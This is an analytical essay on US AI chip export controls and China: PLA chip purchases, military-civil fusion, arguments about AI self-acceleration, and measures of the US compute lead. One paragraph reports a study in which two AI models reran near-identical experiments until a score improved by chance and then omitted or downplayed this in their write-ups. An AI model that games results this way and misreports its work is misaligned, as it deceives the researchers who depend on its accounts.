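The Chinese military's interest in American chips predates the US export controls. CSET's *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 purchase records published in 2020 by Chinese military units and state defence companies. It found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies, and no public orders for high-end AI chips from Huawei or other Chinese designers.

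WireScreen, a business-intelligence company, studied more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 named a specific chip model. The A100 appeared in 177, more than any other, though some of those may date from before October 2022, when the United States banned its sale to China. The 58 records that named the H100 are stronger evidence of demand for restricted chips, since the US government restricted that model from the start. Buyers came from every major branch of the PLA. In the largest contract, the National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015, ordered a cluster of 474 servers for about $55 million. WireScreen also found failed tenders and supplier shortages, so the controls had made buying harder but had not stopped it.

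In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined a broader sample of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, in which the PLA sought systems to find ships and submarines, generate deepfakes, interfere with satellite signals and control more than 80 aircraft at once. They link the PLA's interest in decision-support software partly to a lack of trust in its officers' judgement. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments more than finished weapons. They did not try to count requests by task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks, and they could not tell whether the projects produced anything that worked.

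More recent purchases look small. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). The count covers only contracts its researchers found, and restricted chips are often hidden inside large mixed orders. Bloomberg identified seven military-linked universities that wanted access to H200s but found no sign that they were seeking large numbers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*.

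The PLA also uses Chinese chips. BusinessWorld reported in October 2025 that Reuters had found demand for Huawei chips among PLA affiliates, and McFaul and Bresnick note that many PLA requests require domestic technology. But they also found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, including one for cloud access to Nvidia chips. They do not claim to know how much of this hardware the PLA uses.

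The direct purchases therefore show that Chinese military units want American chips and sometimes get them, but not that they have many. The indirect route through commercial models looks more important. Over six months in 2025, dozens of PLA procurement documents requested tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Another wanted a cyber training range with DeepSeek integration and "intelligent attack" functions. A further request was for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. The PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has also worked with a company on a DeepSeek-powered system, according to CNAS (2026). DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed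 chips, so the PLA benefits from those chips even if it doesn't own any.

### Military-civil fusion

The Chinese government's strategy of military-civil fusion aims to remove the barriers that separate civilian research and business from the armed forces and defence industry, so that civilian innovations also strengthen the military. In December 2024, BIS described the strategy as China's route to a "world class military" by 2049 and cited Chinese state media calling chips its "main battlefield".

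CSET examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 to see who supplies the PLA. Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010, and many advertised products for both civilian and military customers. State-owned companies and defence-linked research institutes still made up eleven of the fifteen organisations that won the most contracts. CSET could not tell whether the fusion policy had caused the newer companies' success. For an exporter, the cause matters less than the fact that most of the newer suppliers were not under US sanctions and looked like ordinary technology firms.

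The supply chain makes buyers even harder to tell apart. WireScreen counted 374 companies behind the transactions it studied, from large listed distributors to one-employee firms that existed only to bid on a single blacklisted buyer's contracts. One company switched from food trading to selling GPUs on the same day it changed its name. Some military buyers asked for Nvidia chips inside Chinese-brand servers so that the purchase looked domestic. At least 23 of Nvidia's listed partners in China have won bids since 2022 to supply organisations blacklisted for military ties, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026), although the records did not show Nvidia products in every deal.

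Rented compute leaves no physical trail, so there is no shipment to stop. The PLA's logistics force, for example, gave the cloud company Paratera a contract worth about $2.8 million for GPU time. Universities pose a similar problem. When Northwestern Polytechnical bought two H200s in October 2026, the buyer on record was its management school.

*Silicon Twist* concluded that the US government could do little to keep chips from particular users in China. It suggested controls based on the chips' technical features instead, which is close to what BIS adopted. But CSET warned that a complete embargo on chips for China would alienate allies and endanger the American chip industry. Under a performance threshold, exporters don't have to guess which of thousands of companies will pass a chip on to the PLA, but civilian buyers lose access too.

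The United States, like China, puts commercial technology to military use, as the Pentagon's contracts show. Chinese officials reject the American reasoning. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington told Bloomberg that China opposes the "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponization" of technology and trade.

### Whether modest clusters are enough

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China does not need Nvidia's chips to build its military and that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them because of security concerns. A company spokesperson called it "silly" to think the Chinese military would depend on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" when China had more than enough chips of its own. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling to China, but considerable evidence supports its position. The United States and the Soviet Union built thermonuclear weapons in the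 1950s with computers far less powerful than a modern phone. Most weapons in service use chips well below the export thresholds. Password cracking, many simulations and much document analysis can run on clusters that even a poor country could afford.

Supporters of the controls reply that small clusters matter too. Analysts cited in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* (Thubron) warn that even a laboratory's worth of chips can help adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download, for cyber operations or autonomous weapons. This is true, but it's an awkward argument for chip controls, because if a single server is enough, no realistic restriction will keep the capability from China. Estimates given to the US Senate in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025.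 One per cent of that would give the PLA 20,000, more than 25 times the November 2026 rule's licensing threshold.

The better reply is that the newest models have an edge over older ones in some tasks. In cyber conflict, defenders also use AI to find and repair weaknesses, so an attacker with last year's model may find that defenders have already fixed the easy ones. By contrast, a guidance chip from 2005 can still guide a missile. Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute who supports tighter controls, points to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities, as a warning. Michael called it a "separate national security moment" even while his department was removing Anthropic's products. Chinese developers would need far more than a laboratory cluster to train a comparable model.

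Militaries and intelligence services might also need large amounts of compute for inference. A small cluster can run one capable model, but a cyber force might want to run thousands of copies against different networks, and an intelligence service might want to examine every image and intercepted message instead of a sample. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) argues that compute sets the scale at which a country can deploy AI, even as models become more efficient. No public document gives a figure for what the PLA would need, and its known purchases are much smaller than such plans would require, so the argument for large military demand is about what the PLA might do with future models.

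A government that is short of chips can supply its armed forces before its online retailers, so Chinese companies would feel a shortage caused by export controls before the PLA did. McFaul and Bresnick's evidence suggests that the controls could still hurt the PLA. If commercial laboratories train China's best models and the PLA adopts them, controls that slow the laboratories also slow the PLA. This effect is delayed and applies only to new models, since the PLA can keep using every DeepSeek model it already has.

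## Why being ahead might matter: reaching a threshold first or adopting widely

Slowing China's AI developers by six months would matter a great deal if a six-month lead could become permanent. It would matter much less if China reached the same capabilities six months later, or if national power depended mainly on how many factories, offices and army units used AI. American policy papers often argue both that the first country to reach a threshold could keep its lead and that national power depends on wide adoption, though these arguments support different chip policies.

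### The threshold argument

Some strategists expect AI to reach a point after which the leader can no longer lose. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most tasks, will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". On this account, export controls were always about AI, and restricting chips was a way to limit it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an article critical of the controls, also traces the October 2022 controls to the fear that China might reach AGI first, and calls the advantages this would bring "unspecified".

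Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives a fuller account of how a lead might last. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it stands to gain from several of the policies it recommends. Its argument has five premises:

1. Compute is the main limit on frontier AI. Talent, data and clever algorithms are of little use to a developer with too few chips.
2. More compute also leads to better algorithms, because researchers find them by running experiments.
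3. AI models do a growing share of this research, so better models help to produce their own successors.
4. The United States can keep China short of compute and can stop Chinese developers from copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.
5. A government can quickly turn better models into power. Anthropic thinks a state could put a new capability, such as autonomous targeting, into the field in "weeks, not years".

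Anthropic argues that, if all this holds, the United States could extend its lead from at least several months in May 2026 to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. In its favourable scenario, China does not get models like the American ones of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. CNAS had likewise expected a compute lead to reinforce itself, making it increasingly hard for other countries to catch up.

Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. It expects an open-ended contest over model capability, adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability, and it ranks model capability first. The threshold in its argument is a point where progress speeds up, whereas the planners Harithas describes seem to expect somebody to win.

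### When a lead grows

AI-assisted research can widen a leader's advantage in capability, but it does not by itself lengthen the lead in time. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart. Each advances by one unit of capability a month until it reaches level 12, where its models become good enough to double its pace. The leader gets there in month 12 and the follower in month 18, by which time the leader is 12 units ahead instead of six. But the follower now also advances by two units a month, so it still reaches every later level six months after the leader.

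Now suppose the follower has fewer chips, so that its models raise its pace to only 1.5 units a month. The leader reaches level 36 in month 24 and the follower in month 34. The lead has grown from six months to ten and keeps growing. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on both AI that helps with research and a lasting difference in compute or something else that sets the pace.

The argument for reaching a threshold first also assumes that the follower doesn't use the leader's tools. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers use American models to speed up their own research. A company that sells its best model to the public gives competitors some of the same speed-up, but keeping the model for its own researchers would mean giving up revenue.

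Even a constant six-month lag could matter more once AI progress is faster. If the pace doubled, a six-month lead would be worth a year of progress at the old rate, giving an attacker a bigger advantage over a defender. But the defender would still reach the attacker's current level in six months, so a government would have to use that advantage before then.

### Evidence from inside the laboratories

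METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and it saw no significant bottleneck ahead. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

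Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, far more than a doubling. The difference is probably partly because the model is new, while METR's estimate covers a whole year. People may also overestimate their own gains, or a shortage of something other than labour, such as chips for experiments, may already be limiting the research.

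The estimate is shaky. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it did so because the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

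The assessment changed some forecasts a great deal. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, had been using a model that, even at its most aggressive settings, gave less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI had just reached that speedup. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Much of the input comes from METR or Anthropic, so the forecasts do not independently confirm either's figures.

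Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further: if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and has also called for far more and better evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)

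Automation could come soon without causing runaway progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, that labour makes research more productive, and the research leads to better models. METR's findings convinced Davidson that AI would fully automate AI research much sooner than expected. They were weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute. Thousands of automated researchers might have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Davidson rejects the strictest version of this objection because the pace of progress has already doubled without a matching acceleration in compute, but thinks a shortage could still slow progress later. Even if progress doesn't run away, Davidson expects full automation to make it two to three times faster.

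It is uncertain how much compute AI would need to improve itself, and the value of withholding chips from a rival depends on the answer. If AI needs little extra compute, a rival with relatively few chips might manage it too, and withholding chips would achieve less. If every advance needs a big experiment, the country with more chips will move faster, but it won't suddenly get so far ahead that rivals can't catch up. Withholding chips is most valuable between these cases, where AI labour speeds up research considerably and compute determines by how much.

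Other evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI still has trouble doing research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method. They compared the results with a recent method from human researchers that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. After Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. Newer models that had probably seen the paper on the human method did better but still fell short of it.

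That is a test of one invention, and Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. OpenAI's internal figures show similarly fast progress from a modest level. Its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026). Some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks the researchers delegated. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they developed some of the ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI and Google data to argue that the tasks AI manages in real work are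 much shorter than forecasts based on benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing.

These findings are compatible with METR's, because an assistant can double a team's pace without being able to replace anyone on it. Premise 3, that AI speeds up AI research, now has good support, though the size of the speedup is uncertain. The inference from that speedup to a lasting national lead has much less support, because METR studied a single American company and the lead also depends on how much AI is helping Chinese developers.

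### Theft and timing

Chip controls do not protect research secrets. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. The theft could immediately erase a year's lead in algorithms, though the controls would still limit how many copies of the stolen model China could run.

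Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause, followed by an international agreement, rather than race to the threshold, because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also urged developers to slow down in September 2026, four months after the company published *2028*, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A government could accept every premise about compounding research and still want the leader to use its lead as time for safety work. Anthropic similarly argues that a close race would push companies to release models without taking precautions.

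When the threshold arrives matters as much as whether there is one. Harithas argues in a CSIS analysis that a country's total stock of chips matters less than whether it can gather enough for one leading developer. GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs to train. Harithas thought China could already assemble 100,000, enough to match the largest American cluster at the time, and could possibly keep up as clusters grew to several hundred thousand. The controls would become a serious obstacle only when one model needed millions of GPUs, perhaps by 2030.

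If AI automates AI research in 2027, new controls may come too late to do much. If it happens in 2045, China will have had two decades to develop its own chips. The case for denying China chips is strongest if the threshold arrives after shortages start to hurt but before China can replace the missing supply.

### The adoption argument

Jeffrey Ding, who earlier developed the formula for strategic assets with Allan Dafoe, gives a different account of how technology changes the balance of power. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines the history of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer. These have many uses and improve for a long time, but they bring large gains only after businesses have changed their equipment, skills and organisation to suit them, which can take decades. Ding argues that the gains go to the country that adopts the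 technology most widely, which may not be the one that invented it.

Ding contrasts this with the older theory of leading sectors, in which a country rises by dominating a few new industries and collecting the profits while rivals struggle to enter. The two theories differ on which country should have come out ahead in the Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914. Germany led the world in chemistry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Under the leading-sector theory, that made Germany the most likely country to replace Britain as the leading economy, but the United States did so instead.

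Ding's explanation centres on machine tools and interchangeable parts. Machines that cut metal to the same shape every time let workers assemble guns from standard components instead of filing each part to fit. American manufacturers then used the same technique to make sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Britain had pioneered many early machine tools, and Europe was ahead in much of basic science, but America's advantage was its large supply of competent mechanical engineers. Colleges founded with federal land grants after 1862 trained many of them, and professional societies agreed on common standards for parts such as screws. Electricity also appeared in this period, but factories took so long to reorganise around electric motors that most of the gains came later.

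A few historical cases cannot prove a theory about great powers, and the United States also had a huge domestic market and plenty of land and coal. AI may also differ from earlier technologies. Machine tools helped to make better machine tools but did not design them, and they could not be installed over the internet as AI software can. Supporters of the threshold argument can fairly reply that a technology able to automate its own development has no close precedent.

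In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, Ding compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence. Their positions are closer than this suggests, because Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and security services. They disagree mainly about how much a capability gap matters.

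### Compute as a source of growth

A rough formula shows how a country with weaker AI could gain more from it:

productivity gain ≈ share of all work that uses AI × average saving on that work

Suppose one country's model cuts costs by 30% wherever people use it, but they use it for only 10% of the nation's work. The country saves about 3% overall. Another country's model cuts costs by only 20%, but people use it for 40% of the work, so that country saves about 8%. A better model can also increase adoption, since people have more reason to use something that works well.

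Compute affects both factors, through training and through inference. Suppose 100 million Chinese workers, about one in seven, each had AI process a million tokens a day, and the model used 100 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight, this would take 2 × 10²⁵ operations a day, as many as two large training runs. It would require about 1.2 million H100s working at a tenth of their peak 8-bit rate, which is more than half of what China had at the end of 2025, by the estimates given to the US Senate. A million tokens a day is a lot for someone who asks a chatbot a few questions, but not for agents that work through documents or code all day. So mass adoption needs plenty of chips, although many can be older models, and they don't have to be in one place.

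American companies are spending far more on this capacity. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend in 2026 alone. Construction adds to economic output while it lasts, but the more durable gains come from how businesses use the computing power. So far, the spending is a better measure of expected growth than of actual growth.

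Chips also need electricity, and China is building power plants fast. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind. American data centres may need 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, roughly 9% of the country's electricity demand, and developers already complain of delays in getting power. An American lead in chips will contribute less to growth if data centres can't connect to the grid on time.

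### What China says it wants

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI to improve many industries and services, rather than to achieve AGI. China's 2017 national AI plan and its more recent AI Plus initiative both focus on putting AI into manufacturing, health care, science, education and government. China's military and security agencies also want to use AI.

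According to Chan, Chinese companies are running several races of their own. They try to make models cheaper to run, for example by using only some of a model's weights for each token. Many release their weights for free, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The government's latest five-year plan also prioritizes robots, which China can draw on its factories and its battery and sensor suppliers to build. The robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

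JPMorganChase describes the same split: the United States is betting on the most advanced models, China on deployment at scale. But export controls partly explain China's choice. Chan attributes it to shortages of compute and capital and to government priorities, and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. With millions more Nvidia chips, Chinese companies might well put more effort into frontier models. Harithas expects Beijing to concentrate compute so that at least one developer can keep up, and to hide important advances until they are complete. Official plans are therefore good evidence of where China is directing its effort now, but weaker evidence of what it would do with more compute or after an American breakthrough.

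### Whether there is anything to win

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, rejects the idea of a threshold. In a 2026 post, it cites its co-founder Milton Mueller's argument that there is no finish line at which the winner gains supreme power. The group sees only gradual progress that uses more and more energy, and it doubts that a lead of six or nine months would decide a conflict between the United States and China. It points out that the United States had faster chips, better intelligence and more precise bombs than Iran, yet could not topple the Iranian government or keep the Strait of Hormuz open.

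The Iranian example is a good reason to doubt that better technology guarantees a political result. It is weaker evidence about a contest between two countries with advanced AI. The evidence of faster research at Anthropic counts against the claim that progress is gradual. Even if progress becomes very fast, Mueller could still be right that there is no finish line, and Anthropic agrees with him on that point.

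Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take rapid progress more seriously. They call advanced AI transformative and plan to study whether it can improve itself. But they expect its effects on society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology improves. However capable the model is, a hospital has to decide who is liable for its mistakes, and a ministry has to change its procedures. The shortcomings of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform are a limit of this kind. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a country could reach a threshold in the laboratory first and spend most of its lead working out how to use the technology.

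Cyber operations are a likely exception, since a small team can use a new model as soon as it has one. A lead of a few months is more likely to matter there than in manufacturing or government.

### What this means for chips

Anyone who expects a threshold within a few years has reason to withhold chips from China now. Lost sales and stronger Chinese competitors in the 2030s would matter little if the United States had already won the important advantage. Anthropic accordingly wants the US government to act against chip smuggling, restrict Chinese access to foreign data centres and tighten controls on chipmaking machines. The November 2026 rule on remote access met part of that request. Anthropic also wants American companies to sell AI outside China.

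If adoption matters most, the priority is cheap, plentiful compute at home. Chan recommends faster permits and grid connections for data centres, more computing power for university researchers and incentives for American companies to release open-weight models. Chan supports keeping export controls but thinks the government should spend less effort on them. In addition to subsidising chips, China is pursuing cheap compute by connecting users in its eastern provinces to data centres in the west, where energy is abundant. By the end of 2025, the hubs in this programme held 80% of the country's computing capacity, according to the Internet Governance Project.

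The same argument supports seeking market share abroad, because customers who build their businesses around American chips and software have less reason to switch to Huawei. This is a strong reason to sell to Brazil or Indonesia. Sales to China are harder to justify on Ding's theory, because every chip that helps a Chinese factory or hospital adopt AI also adds to China's national power. Someone who cares only about relative power could accept the theory and still want to deny China the 1.2 million H100s in the example above. The Internet Governance Project would reply that China can get much of the compute from its own chipmakers or from data centres in Southeast Asia, and that American companies would lose the customers.

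## How a lead in compute is measured

Officials have to decide how far ahead of China they want to be and what to count, whether they hope to reach a threshold first or to keep China's use of AI behind America's. US officials and lawmakers have followed or proposed three policies. Under *relative advantage*, the leader sells its rival technology a fixed distance behind its own best, usually one or two product generations. Under *maximal lead*, the leader tries to stay as far ahead as it can and refuses sales that would narrow the gap. Under a *fixed compute ratio*, the leader sells chips only while its total computing power exceeds a set multiple of its rival's, such as ten times.

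These policies can lead to different decisions about the same chip. Suppose each generation of chips is three times as powerful as the last, and the leader sells chips that are two generations old. The rival's imports are always one-ninth as powerful as the best chips, but they become three times as powerful with every new generation, even if the rival's own engineers make no progress. A maximal-lead policy would keep the existing limit, while a fixed-ratio policy could allow the better chips in smaller numbers.

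### The "sliding scale" and its return

Before 2022, American policymakers generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies, according to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026). When the first Trump administration restricted sales to Chinese chipmakers in 2018, for example, it blocked only a limited set of the newest machines and targeted particular companies.

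Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected this approach in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first controls on AI chips. He described the old policy as a "sliding scale" that required staying only a couple of generations ahead, and said it no longer suited the strategic environment. He said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also argued that export controls could wear down an adversary's army as well as keep technology from it, citing the sanctions on Russia, which had reportedly left its forces using chips from dishwashers.

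Sullivan didn't say how large a lead was possible or how to measure it. The Biden administration set fixed performance limits for chips and tightened them over time. It also restricted the machines China needed to make its own chips. In CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, trade specialist William Reinsch complained within days that Sullivan had ignored the cost to American companies that depend on export revenue.

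Another complaint is that the government never settled what "advanced" meant. Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, points out in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the October 2022 controls covered factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres, when the industry's leaders had already moved on to 7 and 5. (The numbers label generations of chipmaking, and smaller numbers are newer.) Triolo would move the limit to whatever the industry currently considers the cutting edge. But someone who wants the largest possible lead has no reason to accept that standard, because a chip can be old in Taiwan and still be better than anything a Chinese factory can make in quantity. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, still argues for maximising the American advantage by restricting chip exports in the short term and halting the growth of Chinese chipmaking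 in the long term.

The second Trump administration has moved back towards relative advantage. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls, by calling it the company's "fourth-best". When the administration approved the H200 in December 2025, it reportedly planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the state of the art. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had argued that refusing to sell older chips would push Chinese companies to build their own.

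A chip 18 months behind Nvidia's best is still ahead of Huawei's, though. Nvidia's H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory). Phillips-Robins and Tan would therefore tie the export limit to the best chips China can make in commercial quantities. Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary under Biden, but the two take the Trump administration's preference for exports as given and propose a way to limit the damage.

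### Four yardsticks

A country's lead in compute can be measured by its best chip, its number of chips, the total computing power of those chips, or the largest cluster that one developer can use. The size of the American lead depends heavily on the measure.

| Yardstick | Comparison | US lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best chip | Nvidia B300 and Huawei Ascend 950, peak 4-bit operations per second, 2026 | About 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |
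| Number of chips | 14.3 million and 4.6 million, projected for the end of 2025 | About 3 to 1 | CSIS |
| Total compute | All AI chips, weighted by performance, early 2026 | 9 to 1 up to 12 to 1 | Phillips-Robins and Tan |
| Largest cluster | SpaceX's Colossus 2 and Alibaba's Zhangbei site, 1.1 million and 130,000 H100-equivalents, 2026 | About 8 to 1 | Epoch AI |

**Best chip.** Even two chips can be hard to compare, because the gap between them depends on the specification. Nvidia's B300 reads its memory only twice as fast as the best version of Huawei's Ascend 950, so Huawei looks much closer on tasks limited by memory speed. If the Ascend 950 costs around $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. But the Ascend 950 does only half as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. By that measure Huawei is about four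 years behind. The chip's real performance is probably worse than the data sheets suggest, because Huawei's software is less mature.

Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Before the H200 decision, White House officials reportedly concluded that its CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. Representative John Moolenaar (2025), the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, objected in a letter to Lutnick that the Huawei system needs 384 chips to match Nvidia's 72. In his view, total compute is what matters. A country with few chips can build one impressive system by linking them, but not many.

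**Number of chips.** The CSIS projection counted all accelerators equally, although the Chinese total included up to 1.9 million H20s and similar chips. An H20 has only about 15% of the H100's TPP, so 1.9 million H20s would be equivalent to about 285,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the H20s China actually imported before the US government restricted them in April 2025 cost almost $18 billion and were equivalent to around 220,000 H100s.

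**Total compute.** Nvidia's lead over Huawei in current production is much larger when chips are weighted by performance. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a gap of about 4 to 1. Nvidia's average chip is also nearly seven times as powerful, so in H100-equivalents the gap is about 26 to 1, with 23 million for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei. Feith, citing the Institute for Progress, told the Senate that Huawei would make only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

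The weights have to be consistent. CSIS compared China's official target of 300 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second) for its national computing network with 8,840 exaflops at the leading American laboratories, a gap of about 30 to 1. The American figure used the faster 8-bit rate each H100 reaches by skipping zeros. Without that shortcut, which TPP excludes, the gap would be about 15 to 1. It would shrink further if the Chinese target referred to operations on numbers longer than 8 bits.

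**Largest cluster.** The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the gap between the largest American and Chinese sites changes quickly. When Alibaba's Zhangbei site reached 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, the American record was 470,000, less than four times as much. By the middle of the year, the ratio was more than eight. American data centres had passed Zhangbei's January level between 11 and 16 months earlier, a smaller lead than either ratio might suggest. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is smaller than Zhangbei, at an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, and should reach only 141,000 by early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

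A Chinese developer could use more computing power than the largest known site provides. Chinese companies are reportedly already training models across several data centres, and Harithas expects the government to pool chips for at least one leading developer. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. China had a little under two million. If the Chinese government had given one developer half of the country's chips, that developer could have matched OpenAI's research and training capacity on paper, but everyone else in China would have had to share the other half. The chips also belong to competing companies and are of many types, which makes them harder to use together.

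The best measure of a lead depends on the argument for having one. If victory depends on training one exceptional model first, the most important measures are the size of the largest cluster and how much compute a developer has for experiments. If national power comes from using AI throughout the economy, total compute is a better measure. A government can learn little about cluster size or total compute from the best chip, though better chips lower the cost of both.

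### Location, ownership and use

Estimates of total compute also depend on the rule for counting a chip as American or Chinese. A chip can be in Malaysia, belong to an American company and be used by a Chinese one.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates compute by location, using customs records and domestic production figures. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) measures ownership instead. It found that at the end of 2025, the five largest American cloud and internet companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies owned just over 5%, a ratio of about 14 to 1 even without other American owners.

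The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips, and including them closes much of the gap between the two results. Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. Adding these to the Chinese share reduces the five companies' lead to between 8 and 9 to 1. Neither estimate counts the compute that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres towards China's share. The 10-to-1 figure common in Washington is therefore plausible, but anyone who quotes it should say which chips it includes.

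### What exports do to the ratio

A ratio changes with what both countries add each year:

new ratio = (US stock + US additions) ÷ (Chinese stock + Chinese production + imports)

Suppose the United States starts with 10 units of compute and China with 1. Over the next year, the United States adds 10, while China makes 1 and imports 2. The totals are now 20 and 4, so the ratio has fallen from 10:1 to 5:1, even though the United States added more than three times as much as China. Without the imports, the totals would have been 20 and 2, and the ratio would have stayed at 10:1. If American buyers had bought those chips instead, the totals would have been 22 and 2, and the ratio would have risen to 11:1.

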